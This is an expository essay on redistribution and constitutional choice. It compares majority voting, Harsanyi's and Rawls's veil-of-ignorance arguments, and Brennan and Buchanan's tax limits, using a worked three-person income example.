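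In the three-person economy, an unconstrained majority of the two lower earners could tax only the earner of 120. If the share of revenue lost is again half the tax rate, they get most by taking all of her income. Half of it is lost, they split the other 60 equally, and the three incomes become 50, 70 and 0. For a person with an equal chance of each place, average income falls from 60 without redistribution to 40, the worst possible income falls from 20 to 0, and the two lowest incomes together fall from 60 to 50. Nobody who dislikes risk, however slightly or strongly, would choose this outcome in advance over no redistribution, so the claim that majorities go too far holds here for all of them.

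The overextension claim holds less generally if the constitution confines the majority to a tax-and-grant scheme. The earner of 40 then pays his share of every increase and stops supporting increases at one third. By the formula above, a person who expects to earn 60 wants a rate of *k*/(60 + *k*), which is less than one third if *k* is below 30 and more if it is above. A majority can therefore redistribute less than cautious people would have agreed on beforehand. (The formula is unreliable for extreme caution. When *k* exceeds 120, it gives rates above two thirds, at which even the lowest earner loses.) If taxes caused no loss at all, a majority of below-average earners and a risk-averse person behind a veil would both choose complete equality, and there would be no overextension. The claim applies mainly to majorities that can choose who pays, and it is a weak objection to taxes that fall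 on everyone at the same rate.

A majority with a free hand might not help the poor either. Buchanan and Tullock point out that nothing in their model ensures that transfers run from rich to poor. In the example, the highest earner stands to lose everything, so she has good reason to buy off one of the other two. If she pays the earner of 40 a sum of 35 to change sides, he will have 75 instead of 70, and she will keep 85. The lowest earner would get nothing, and his new opponents could go on to tax him as well. The insurance was meant for him, but he has the least to offer a partner. He might win the middle earner back with a counter-offer, but his protection would then depend on the outcome of such bargaining and provide little insurance.

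Fear of unwanted transfers can also keep people from handing useful work to the government. Buchanan and Tullock's example is the development of American river basins. A basin crosses several states, so a single national plan might use its water best. But if the money comes from general taxes, a citizen may expect a long series of projects that benefit other regions at his expense, and he may reasonably prefer to let some water go to waste. Anyone who adds up a project's benefits without asking who will pay will miss this objection. Chapter 13 has no figures on how often the fear outweighs the benefits.

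### Risk aversion and the size of the required majority

A person who fears being outvoted could ask for a higher majority threshold. Attanasi, Corazzini and Passarelli (2017), whose model Papini reviews, treat a future vote as a lottery with three outcomes: a person's side wins, it loses, or neither side reaches the threshold and nothing changes. Raising the threshold makes both winning and losing less likely.

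With three voters, each equally likely to support either side, a given voter wins under simple majority unless both of the others oppose her, so she has a three-quarters chance of winning and a one-quarter chance of losing. Under unanimity she has only a one-quarter chance of winning, but she never loses. Simple majority is better for her if a loss hurts her less than twice as much as a win pleases her, and unanimity is better if it hurts more than that. In general, more risk-averse people want higher thresholds, while people who are overconfident about how others will vote want lower ones.

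These calculations assume that voters know the odds. Papini argues that they do not, and that the relevant attitude is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of situations in which the odds are unknown. Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion usually don't go together, so a person who accepts a fair bet may still dislike betting on something he cannot estimate. Papini's main evidence is a 2014 experiment by Attanasi and colleagues in which participants received private information, like an exit poll, about how some of the others would vote. That information fully determined the threshold they wanted. But someone who treated the vote as an ordinary risk would also revise the odds after seeing a poll, so the experiment does not clearly separate the two explanations. Ambiguity aversion is more convincing on general grounds, because no one can estimate the chance of being in the minority on tax bills thirty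 years from now.

For redistribution, either kind of caution makes a person want both generous insurance against a low income and protection against being outvoted. A high threshold makes her less likely to be outvoted, but it also makes generous insurance harder to pass. In the three-person economy, a tax rate of one third wins two votes out of three against no tax. It would pass under a two-thirds rule, but a three-quarters rule would block it and leave the lowest earner with 20. A threshold protects whatever distribution of income already exists, so it does little for someone whose main fear is poverty.

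Buchanan and Tullock suggest that a person who expects heavy costs from redistribution by majority vote may oppose all direct transfers by ordinary vote and try to secure his income insurance through the constitution. He could write an insurance scheme into it or seek rules of property and equal opportunity that make the distribution of income tolerable in the first place. Wicksell had also preferred reforming property to redistributing income through the budget.

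Buchanan and Tullock think actual constitutions support this view. Most prohibit arbitrary transfers between particular people and require the state to classify people on some general basis. They also observe that Western governments rarely redistributed income as such, but combined progressive taxes with public services that especially benefited some groups, which redistributed much more than voters would have allowed directly. They therefore doubted Musgrave's proposal to separate the part of the budget that provides services from the part that redistributes. If the two were separated, they argued, people who feared unrestricted transfers would give the government less power to redistribute than it already had.

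The observation holds up poorly today. Rich democracies now spend large sums on unemployment benefits, child allowances and pensions, and they decide most of these by ordinary majority vote. Bans on arbitrary transfers also don't show that drafters were thinking about insurance, because property owners who knew exactly what they had to lose would have wanted the same clauses.

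## What Harsanyi and Rawls say would be chosen behind a veil of ignorance

Buchanan and Tullock's citizens keep what they know about their own prospects, so a person who expects to earn 90 can refuse a scheme that everyone else wants. Harsanyi and Rawls imagine people choosing without that knowledge, behind a veil of ignorance, so that nobody can favour himself. But no one has ever been in that situation, and Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what a rational person in it would choose.

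| | Who chooses | What they know about their own position | Are they real people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Tullock | Citizens agreeing on durable rules | Their present circumstances, but not how the rules will affect them later | Yes |
| Harsanyi | One person judging which society is better | Nothing they allow themselves to use; every position counts as equally likely | Yes, but in an imagined situation |
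| Rawls | Representatives, one for each citizen | Nothing about the citizen, and no basis for estimating the odds | No |

The last column limits what each theory can claim. If real citizens accept a rule before they know whom it will favour, those who later lose by it have consented to it. Harsanyi and Rawls cannot appeal to this consent, because the choice they describe is imagined. They offer a standard for judging institutions, and its authority depends on whether the imagined choice is fair.

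### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi gave the first version of the argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). According to Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), the argument takes up only a few lines of that paper, and economists now call it the impartial observer theorem. Harsanyi developed the idea in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and restated it in reply to Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975).

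Suppose a rich man prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official. Harsanyi calls this a personal preference. The man would be making a moral judgment if he chose between the two systems without knowing his place in either. Harsanyi makes this precise as follows:

1. The society has *n* members, and the chooser supposes that he has the same probability, 1/*n*, of taking the place of each of them.
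2. Taking someone's place includes taking on that person's tastes, so he values each place by the utility function of the person in it.
3. He maximizes expected utility, which means that he multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

The expected utility of living in a society is then

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*,

which is the average utility of its members. The chooser therefore prefers whichever society has the higher average utility.

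The algebra takes one line, so whether the argument succeeds depends on its assumptions. "Utility" here has the technical meaning that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it in the 1940s, and a person's utilities are inferred from her choices between gambles. For example, her utility can be set at 0 for an income of 20 and at 1 for an income of 120. If she is indifferent between a certain income of 40 and a gamble with a 39 per cent chance of 120 and a 61 per cent chance of 20, her utility for 40 is 0.39.

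Everyone counts equally in the average because the chooser has the same chance of being each person. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that in 1955 Harsanyi thought he could get this result without a separate ethical assumption of equality. In 1975 he allowed the equal chances to be read either as the reasonable estimate for somebody who knows nothing or simply as the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. The second reading is safer because it doesn't depend on any theory of probability, but it assumes equality from the start.

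The second step requires comparisons between people. A person judging whether a student dormitory should serve a lot of fish has to consider the students' taste for fish rather than his own. Harsanyi argues that the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would have that person's utility function. In principle, then, comparing two people means comparing two lives that the chooser might have had. Harsanyi admits that such comparisons are often wrong in practice.

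### The tax rates that an impartial observer would choose

The three-person economy avoids this difficulty if all three people have the same utility function. Economists usually pick one from a family with a single adjustable number, ε. Someone with a final income of *c* has utility

*c*^(1−ε) / (1 − ε),

or log *c* when ε is 1. An additional unit of income then adds *c*^(−ε) to utility. If ε is 0, it adds the same amount for everyone. If ε is 1, it adds twice as much for someone with half the income, and if ε is 2, four times as much.

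Behind Harsanyi's veil, ε describes how much the chooser dislikes risk, while in a social welfare function it describes aversion to inequality. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, because expected utility with equal chances is the sum of the three utilities divided by three.

Consider a chooser with ε = 1 and a tax rate of 30 per cent. One more percentage point of tax would give the lowest earner another 0.22 and the middle earner 0.02, and it would cost the highest earner 0.78. In total the three lose by it. But a person with logarithmic utility cares about percentage changes, and these are gains of 0.75 and 0.05 per cent against a loss of 0.79 per cent. They almost cancel out, so the best rate is very close to 30 per cent. The same calculation for other values of ε gives the following rates:

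| ε | Best tax rate | Final income, earner of 20 | Final income, earner of 40 | Final income, earner of 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 26.5 | 42.7 | 107.6 | 58.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 29.3 | 43.3 | 99.1 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 43% | 31.7 | 43.0 | 88.6 | 54.4 |
| 5 | 57% | 33.0 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 50.3 |

A risk-neutral chooser (ε = 0) wants no redistribution, because she cares only about average income and every tax lowers it. A chooser with ε = 1 gives up 2.7 of average income to reduce her risk. She values the untaxed gamble as much as a certain income of 45.8, and the gamble at her preferred tax rate as much as a certain income of 50.1.

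Harsanyi's argument therefore does not settle how much to redistribute. Two people can accept every step of it but choose different values of ε, and so disagree about whether the tax rate should be 19 or 57 per cent. The main task for tax policy is therefore to find the right ε.

### Whether utility under risk measures welfare

Rawls objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. He thought a timid person should not get more from the state just because she is timid. Harsanyi replied that a person's willingness to gamble is evidence of how much each outcome matters to them, which is morally relevant. Suppose a man pays 5 dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 1,000 dollars, although the ticket is worth only 1 dollar on average. Harsanyi's explanation is that the man badly needs a large sum and hardly misses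 a small one.

This could explain the purchase, but the man may simply enjoy gambling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if to maximize the expected value of some function. The function summarizes the person's choices, but the proof does not imply that it also measures how well off the person is. If it does not, the average that Harsanyi's observer maximizes is not average welfare. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark later worked it out in detail.

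The difference affects the tax rate. Suppose that a person's welfare is the square root of her income and that she is cautious about welfare itself, so she ranks gambles by the expected logarithm of her welfare. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the original number, so she chooses between gambles exactly like someone with ε = 1. Harsanyi's observer would pick a tax rate of 30 per cent for a society of such people, but a utilitarian maximizing their total welfare would use the square root and pick 19 per cent. Nobody could tell from how these people gamble or insure themselves that their welfare is the square root of their income rather than its logarithm.

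Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, defends the link between the two. He accepts that expected utility theory does not by itself provide a measure of well-being. But he argues that we can justify what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis by considering together how good adds up under risk, across people and over time. This hypothesis says that the best prospect for a person is the one with the greatest expected good. If he is right, a person cannot reasonably be cautious about welfare itself, and the woman in the example is making a mistake.

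The objection is much weaker against an argument about what cautious people would choose for themselves, because that argument depends only on how people rank gambles, which their choices reveal. But it is a serious problem for anyone who estimates ε from insurance purchases and then uses it to decide how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone poorer, because that step also needs an ethical argument.

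### Rawls's original position and the maximin rule

Rawls set out his alternative in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines an original position in which each citizen has a representative, who acts like a trustee. The representatives do not know the race, sex, talents, wealth or religion of the citizens they act for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also do not know their society's political system or level of economic development. But they know general facts about economics and psychology, and that citizens will want what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions of self-respect. They do not bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they compare principles from a fixed list two at a time and must agree unanimously on the one that survives.

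Rawls argues that people behind the veil would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (the difference principle). The first principle takes priority over the second, and fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle.

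The difference principle can permit a lot of inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several possible economies by the average lifetime incomes of three groups. In one, each group gets 10,000. In another, the groups get 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000, and in a third, they get 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. The difference principle selects the second because its poorest group does best. If the groups are the same size, the third economy has more than twice the average income of the second, but Rawls would reject it because the richer groups gain at the poorest group's expense.

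In the three-person economy, the least advantaged person is the earner of 20. Her income peaks at 33.3, when the tax rate is two thirds. At a rate of 100 per cent, everyone would have 30. The difference principle therefore stops well short of equality, because raising the rate above two thirds would lose her more through the added excess burden than she would gain from the added redistribution. The rates in the table also approach two thirds as ε rises without bound.

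Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls thought it reasonable under three conditions:

- The choosers have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
- They can guarantee themselves an outcome that is quite satisfactory, so they care little about getting more.
- The other options could leave them with an outcome they could not tolerate.

Rawls thinks the original position meets these conditions when the alternative is the principle of average utility. That principle might permit a majority to restrict the religious or political freedom of a small minority if the majority gained enough by it. A trustee who does not know whether her citizen belongs to the minority should not take that chance. The choice is also final, so nobody can choose again if it turns out badly.

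This is a good argument for guaranteeing the basic liberties but a much weaker one for a tax rate of two thirds. In the three-person economy, the chooser knows there are three places and knows the income in each. She may well care about having more than 33.3, and whether an income of 20 is intolerable depends on what it will buy. Rawls came to agree that the maximin rule could not support the difference principle by itself, and regretted having given the opposite impression. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he insists that maximin as a standard for distributing income and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he promises reasons for the distributive standard that do not depend on the rule for choice.

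### Harsanyi's attack on maximin

Harsanyi had already written his reply to the 1971 book by then, and it is scathing about maximin. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which he can take only if he flies out at once. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death, and maximin requires him to refuse it however small the risk and however much he wants to go. A person who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. Rawls agreed that maximin would be irrational as a general rule of choice, but answered that he had defended it only for the unusual conditions of the original position.

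Harsanyi also thought it impossible to choose without probabilities. He imagines offering someone a choice between two free bets, one that pays 100 dollars if a certain candidate wins the next election and one that pays 100 dollars if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be silly. Someone who takes the first acts as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and someone who takes the second acts as if the chance is at most even. In the same way, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were practically certain, whether or not he thinks in those terms.

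The tax example supports Harsanyi up to a point. A risk-neutral person would want a tax rate of two thirds only if she expected to earn 20, which means being sure of ending up in the lowest place. But someone who gives all three places an equal chance and is extremely averse to risk wants practically the same rate. So a person who chooses two thirds may have either an absurd belief about the odds or an extreme aversion to risk, and Harsanyi would presumably have found the aversion just as hard to justify.

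Harsanyi's moral objections are to the difference principle itself. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. On his reading, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, whereas common sense favors the patient it would help more. He makes the same objection to spending a society's surplus on training that would barely help a severely disabled person when it could give a gifted student the education she longs for. In both cases, he rejects giving the worst-off person's interest absolute priority, however small that person's gain and however large everyone else's loss.

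Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which applies to a society's main institutions and not to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this defence singularly inept. He argued that the same question arises when a national health service divides its staff among hundreds of thousands of patients, and that it would be strange if moral principles changed above a certain number of people.

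Rawls has a better answer to these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* notes that in his later work the least advantaged are people within the normal range of health and ability who do their share of the work, typically those on the lowest wages. Other principles govern the care of people with serious illnesses or disabilities. The difference principle therefore doesn't apply to the patients and the student, but it still gives the least advantaged absolute priority in taxation. When the tax rate in the three-person economy rises from 60 per cent to two thirds, the lowest earner gains 0.13 and the other two lose 7.7 between them, which looks like a bad exchange even though no medical case is involved.

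Harsanyi was less critical of maximin as a working tool. He thought it had an advantage in studying income taxes, because it needs few comparisons between people and no exact utility function. He reasoned that if a study based on maximin found that the top tax rate should be 50 per cent, a utilitarian could infer that the right rate was no higher, and presumably only a little lower. In the three-person economy, maximin does give an upper limit, but at 67 per cent it is far above the 30 per cent that a person with ε = 1 wants. She would even prefer no redistribution to the maximin rate, because no redistribution is worth as much to her as receiving 45.8 for certain, and the maximin rate only 44.6.

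The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Harsanyi quotes, expected the two principles to have very similar consequences in the real world, and thought maximin would be unacceptable if they did not. Comparing their consequences is the right test, and the result depends on how much is lost through redistribution. If taxes caused no loss, both principles would lead to complete equality here for any ε above zero.

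*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler 2018) argues that neither man made a technical error in decision theory. Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, which expresses an ideal of impersonality, in which it does not matter whose utility is whose. Rawls rules out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between separate people. This seems right about the deeper disagreement, and it explains why examples about aeroplanes did not end it. But it also means that a thought experiment cannot settle the disagreement on its own, because each man built his own ideal into his description of the veil.

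### Reciprocity, commitment and a guaranteed minimum

Rawls's later case for the difference principle starts from equal division and does not rely on the maximin rule or on an aversion to risk. He thinks that because nobody deserves to be born talented or rich, citizens who regard one another as equals should begin by asking what would justify unequal shares.

In the three-person economy, everyone has 30 at a tax rate of 100 per cent. All three gain as the rate falls to two thirds, where they have 33.3, 40 and 66.7. If the rate falls further, the lowest earner begins to lose, while the other two keep gaining for a while. Rawls's idea of reciprocity is that the better-off should not improve their position at the expense of the worse-off, so the cuts should stop at two thirds. At the majority's rate of one third, the lowest earner has 3.3 less than at two thirds, the middle earner has 3.3 more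 and the highest earner has 30 more.

The conclusion depends mostly on the starting point. Someone who took untaxed incomes as the natural baseline would start at 20, 40 and 120 and find that even the first point of tax benefits two people at the expense of the third. Rawls defends his baseline of equal division by arguing that people do not deserve their talents. Someone can accept that claim and still doubt that equal division follows, since nobody deserves an equal share of what other people's talents produce either.

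Rawls also argues from what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties are making an agreement, and they cannot agree in good faith to a principle that they might be unable to live by. *The Strains of Commitment* stresses that this does not depend on any argument about rational choice under uncertainty. Someone who makes an agreement in good faith, unlike a gambler, cannot accept a small chance of ruin while intending to back out if it happens. The parties must therefore reject average utility if it might require some people to bear intolerable burdens, even if the gamble is a good one.

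Harsanyi thought the better-off would have grounds for complaint too. If the original position had really happened, anyone except the worst-off person could reproach an ancestor for voting to give the worst-off undue priority. Rawls answered that the difference principle requires people who already have more to forgo a further gain, whereas a utilitarian principle may require those who have least to accept still less, for life, so that others can prosper. The strength of this answer depends on the amounts. In the move from one third to two thirds, the highest earner gives up nine times as much as the lowest gains, though he still has twice her income afterwards.

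Restricted utility, as Rawls calls it, is a stronger rival to his own principles than plain average utility. It keeps the basic liberties and fair opportunity, guarantees a minimum income, and beyond that maximizes average utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls admits that mixed principles like this are much harder to argue against. They protect liberty, so his best arguments don't apply to them. They also rule out the intolerable outcomes, so the third condition for using maximin isn't met.

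The tax rate that a mixed principle implies depends almost entirely on the minimum. Suppose, for simplicity, that the choosers want the highest average income that still guarantees everyone a given amount. One version that the encyclopedia mentions sets the minimum at one third of the median market income. That would be 13.3 in the three-person economy, where everybody already has at least 20, so the best tax rate is zero. A minimum of 25 requires a rate of 14 per cent. A minimum of 30, half the mean income, requires a rate of exactly one third, which is also the rate that the majority chooses. Raising the minimum from 30 to 33.3, the highest that taxes can secure, requires a rate of two thirds and reduces average income by 10.

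Rawls objected that the minimum is vague, so citizens would quarrel endlessly over where to set it and the better-off would keep trying to lower it. The difference principle, he argued, gives a definite answer. He also distinguished two ways people may react when they find their commitments too much for them. Some grow bitter and turn to violence, which a minimum that covers basic needs may prevent. Others withdraw from public life because they feel society has left them behind, and Rawls doubted that such a minimum would be enough for them.

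Neither objection is decisive. The difference principle gives a definite answer only if people agree on how strongly taxes discourage work, and they argue about that as much as about the minimum. For the second objection, the encyclopedia cites the low political participation of the poorest citizens in modern welfare states. This fits Rawls's account, but poor people may stay out of politics for other reasons, and they might not take part even if taxes followed the difference principle. Rawls himself thought the case against restricted utility was less clear than the case against average utility. Someone who accepts his argument for equal liberties can therefore reasonably reject a tax rate of two thirds.

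### Whether the majority's rate is too high

Buchanan and Tullock claimed that majorities redistribute too much compared with what people would have agreed on in advance. The rates chosen behind a veil give several versions of that standard. Under all of them, a majority should not take everything from the highest earner. For a tax-and-grant scheme, the judgment depends on the version used. The majority's rate of one third is too high for a risk-neutral chooser, who wants zero, and slightly too high for one with ε = 1. It is too low for a chooser with ε = 2, and is half of what the difference principle requires.

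At a rate of one third, one more point of tax gives the lowest earner 0.2, leaves the middle earner's income unchanged and takes 0.8 from the highest earner. The chooser is therefore content with the rate if a unit of income counts four times as much for the lowest earner as for the highest. Their final incomes are 30 and 96.7, a ratio of 3.2, and 3.2 raised to the power of about 1.18 is four. Someone with ε below 1.18 thinks the majority redistributes too much, and someone with a higher ε thinks it redistributes too little. The overextension claim therefore depends on how cautious people are, unless one rejects risk as the standard, as Rawls came to do for the difference principle.

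Near the dividing line, the disagreement is over small amounts. For a person with ε = 1, the majority's rate is worth the same as a guaranteed income of 50.09, compared with 50.13 for her own best rate. For a person with ε = 2, the figures are 44.9 and 45.4. Both people would find an untaxed economy much worse than either rate.

The choice depends both on how cautious the choosers are and on features of the income distribution that a majority ignores. The table returns to the four economies used earlier to illustrate those features, each with a mean income of 60.

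| Incomes | Majority | Veil, ε = 1 | Veil, ε = 2 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 120 | 33% | 30% | 43% | 67% |
| 35, 40, 105 | 33% | 18% | 27% | 42% |
| 20, 60, 100 | 0 | 25% | 39% | 67% |
| 20, 30, 130 | 50% | 35% | 47% | 67% |

In the second economy, where the lowest earner has 35, the choosers with ε = 1 and ε = 2 reduce their rates by more than a third, but the majority's rate does not change, so both now find it too high. In the third, both find the majority's rate too low, because it leaves a person with 20 without help that anyone at all averse to risk would have wanted to guarantee. In the fourth, the majority sets a higher rate than either chooser wants, because the middle earner is now poor enough to want a high tax out of self-interest.

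Maximin depends only on the lowest income, so it gives the same rate in three of the four economies, although the middle earner's income ranges from 30 to 60. Majority voting similarly depends only on the median voter's income once the mean is fixed. Rawls's representatives could not have specified any of these rates, because they do not know their society's incomes. They choose only the principle, and Rawls leaves the tax to be worked out at a later stage, when more information is available.

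## Majority rule under constitutional limits on taxes and transfers

A constitution can let the majority set taxes but limit its choices, for example by requiring that everyone pay the same rate. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) compare several such limits by the incomes each would produce in a community of three people.

Brennan and Buchanan assume that more equal incomes are better and ask which rules would bring them about. In their view, most writing on distributive justice skips this question and asks how somebody ought to divide a pie. If one person had the power to divide it and was as selfish as everyone else, that person would keep all of it. If the person was generous enough to share, the others would presumably be generous too and would give away some of their income voluntarily. In a democracy nobody has this power, and incomes result from what many people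 do under the rules in force, so Brennan and Buchanan compare the rules.

### No limits on the majority

The analysis begins with a majority that can transfer any amount from anyone, with no income lost in the transfer. In a three-person economy with a total income of 180, the two lower earners could vote to take 90 each and leave the top earner, who makes 120, with nothing. At the next election, the top earner could offer the lowest earner 100 and keep 80, and together they would outvote the middle earner, who would get nothing. The middle earner could then offer the top earner 95 and keep 85. After that, the two lower earners would both gain by going back to 90 each. Every division loses to some other division, so the winning coalition keeps changing, which economists call cycling.

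Two people in power have a reason to promise to stay together, because otherwise each has an even chance of being left out next time. But neither gains by turning down a better offer while the other is still free to accept one. If the pact held, the same person would lose everything in election after election.

Market earnings make no difference under this rule. Over many elections, each of the three people can expect the same average income of 60, although at any given moment one of them has nothing. Brennan and Buchanan complain that the usual criteria of distributive justice offer no way to judge incomes that fluctuate this way.

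The total of 180 would not last either. Someone who may lose everything at the next election has little reason to save, learn a trade or start a business. People would also put time and money into joining the winning coalition. Economists call this rent seeking, which means putting effort into capturing income instead of producing it. Everyone might therefore expect to be better off if the constitution limited what a majority could take.

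### Limits on the tax

The mildest limit in the chapter restricts the majority to an income tax with a single rate, which it may still impose on the minority alone. With several rates, the majority could take more without discouraging work, because it could charge a high rate on a person's first earnings, which she will earn anyway, and a low rate on what she earns in her last few hours. Restricting the tax to income also protects her savings and property from seizure, though not the income they bring in.

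The majority pays none of the tax, so it sets the rate that raises the most revenue, which is below 100 per cent. Suppose a tax reduces a person's earnings by the same percentage as the rate. Someone who would earn 120 without the tax earns 72 at a rate of 40 per cent and pays 28.8. At 50 per cent she earns 60 and pays 30, and at 60 per cent she earns 48 and pays 28.8. The majority therefore chooses 50 per cent, and she keeps 30. Coalitions still cycle, but people who can earn more also keep more when they are in the minority. The waste is large because the minority bears the whole excess burden, which gives the majority no reason to limit it.

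If the constitution requires the same rate for everyone, the majority must tax itself too, though it can still keep all the revenue. Without an excess burden, this requirement would achieve nothing, because the majority would tax everyone at 100 per cent and divide the revenue among its members. With an excess burden, each rate increase costs the majority some income, so it stops before revenue peaks. The table applies the same-rate rule to the three-person economy, where a share *t*/2 of revenue is lost as before. It assumes that each pair chooses the rate that maximizes its joint income and splits the revenue equally.

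| Coalition | Tax rate | Final income, earner of 20 | Final income, earner of 40 | Final income, earner of 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 67% | 46.7 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 140.0 |
| 20 and 120 | 22% | 33.3 | 31.1 | 111.1 | 175.6 |
| 40 and 120 | 11% | 17.8 | 45.0 | 116.1 | 178.9 |
| Average | | 32.6 | 43.1 | 89.1 | 164.8 |

A coalition that includes the highest earner chooses a low rate, because so much of the tax would come from her. The lowest earner therefore loses only 2.2 when he is in the minority, while she loses 80. Brennan and Buchanan stress this result, since equal tax rates look like a protection for the rich and yet help the poor under majority rule. The lowest earner averages 32.6 here. If majorities could tax the minority alone, he would average 26.7 and have nothing whenever he was left out. (That zero is an exaggeration, because earnings in the three-person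 economy do not fall when the tax rises, so the majority would go all the way to 100 per cent.)

Equal tax rates do not stop the cycling. When the two lower earners are in power, the highest earner can propose a tax of 22 per cent and offer the lowest earner nearly all the revenue. The lowest earner would then have 50 instead of 46.7, and the highest earner would have 94.4 instead of 40.

### Equal grants and the perverse response to poverty

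Cycling stops if the government must also pay out the revenue in equal grants. Under this tax-and-grant scheme, voters choose only the tax rate, and the median voter's preferred rate of one third wins. The highest earner wants a lower rate and the lowest earner wants a higher one, so they cannot agree on an alternative. The result is the same at every election, and the only waste in the model is the excess burden of 10.

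A problem with majority rule is that it can lower the tax rate when the poor become poorer. Suppose the lowest earner's income falls from 20 to 5 and nothing else changes. Mean income falls from 60 to 55. Another point of tax still costs the middle earner 0.4, but it now raises only 0.55 per head instead of 0.6, so his preferred rate drops from one third to 1 − 40/55, or 27 per cent. The grant falls from 16.7 to 13.0. The lowest earner ends up with 16.6, compared with 18.6 if the rate had stayed at one third, while the middle earner gains only 0.1 from the lower rate.

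People choosing behind a veil would raise the rate, because the worst place they might occupy has become much worse.

| Who chooses the rate | Lowest earner has 20 | Lowest earner has 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 33% | 27% |
| Behind a veil, ε = 1 | 30% | 43% |
| Behind a veil, ε = 2 | 43% | 58% |
| Maximin | 67% | 91% |

Brennan and Buchanan conclude that majority rule ties redistribution to "the wrong parameter", the gap between median and mean income rather than inequality. If the middle earner's income rises from 40 to 50, the lowest earner's share of total income shrinks, but the majority cuts the tax rate to 21 per cent. The majority sometimes changes the rate as an egalitarian would wish. If the highest income rises from 120 to 150, for example, it raises the rate to 43 per cent.

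The perverse effect is large here because the lowest earner represents a third of the population. Suppose instead that the poorest fifth has 4 per cent of all income and loses half of it. Mean income falls by 2 per cent, and the majority's preferred tax rate falls from one third to 32 per cent. In a real country, the bigger problem would be that self-interested voters barely respond to poverty.

### A tax rate fixed in the constitution

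People choosing a constitution could avoid this by fixing the tax rate, or the size of the grant, in the constitution so that no later coalition could change it. The table compares the rate that choosers with ε = 1 would fix to the other rules. The averages assume that each possible coalition is in power equally often and that, where one person would otherwise pay everything, the other two split the proceeds.

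| Rule | Average, earner of 20 | Average, earner of 40 | Average, earner of 120 | Worst result for earner of 20 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, transfers without loss | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 180 |
| Tax on the minority alone | 26.7 | 38.3 | 85.0 | 0 | 150 |
| Same rate for all, revenue to the majority | 32.6 | 43.1 | 89.1 | 17.8 | 164.8 |
| Same rate for all, equal grants, majority sets the rate | 30.0 | 43.3 | 96.7 | 30.0 | 170 |
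| Same rate for all, equal grants, constitution sets the rate at 30% | 29.3 | 43.3 | 99.1 | 29.3 | 171.8 |

Brennan and Buchanan find, to their surprise, that a grant fixed in this way does not necessarily help the poorest with the least excess burden. When everyone pays the same tax rate and the majority keeps the revenue, the lowest earner is left with 32.6 on average, and the excess burden averages 15.2. An equal grant that left him with 32.6 every year would require a tax rate of 51 per cent and create an excess burden of 23.4, because two thirds of the money would go to the other two people.

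That comparison leaves out risk. As coalitions change, the lowest earner ends up with 46.7, 33.3 or 17.8. If he cannot save and his ε is 1, this is worth the same to him as a steady 30.2, which an equal grant can provide at a tax rate of 35 per cent and with an excess burden of 10.7. The constitutional grant therefore gives a cautious person the same benefit as majority voting with a lower excess burden.

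A fixed grant also ends the struggle to get into the winning coalition. Even a lowest earner who was indifferent to risk would be better off with a fixed grant if that struggle wasted more than 8.2 on average, which is less than 5 per cent of total income before tax. Brennan and Buchanan think the waste could well be large, but they do not estimate it. Avoiding this waste is a good reason to require equal grants but a weaker reason to fix the rate as well, because equal grants already end cycling when the majority sets the rate.

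Third, they remark that "transfer" is a misleading name for such a grant. Under a constitutional rate of 30 per cent, the highest earner would own 70 per cent of what she produced, and everyone would own an equal share in part of what the others produced. The government would not be taking from the rich out of generosity or envy. Citizens of Western democracies already have claims on one another's earnings, but unlike these constitutional shares, those claims change with election results. This security has some value because people plan their lives around what they own. But calling the grant property does not determine how large it should be, and there are democratic objections to taking that decision away from later voters.

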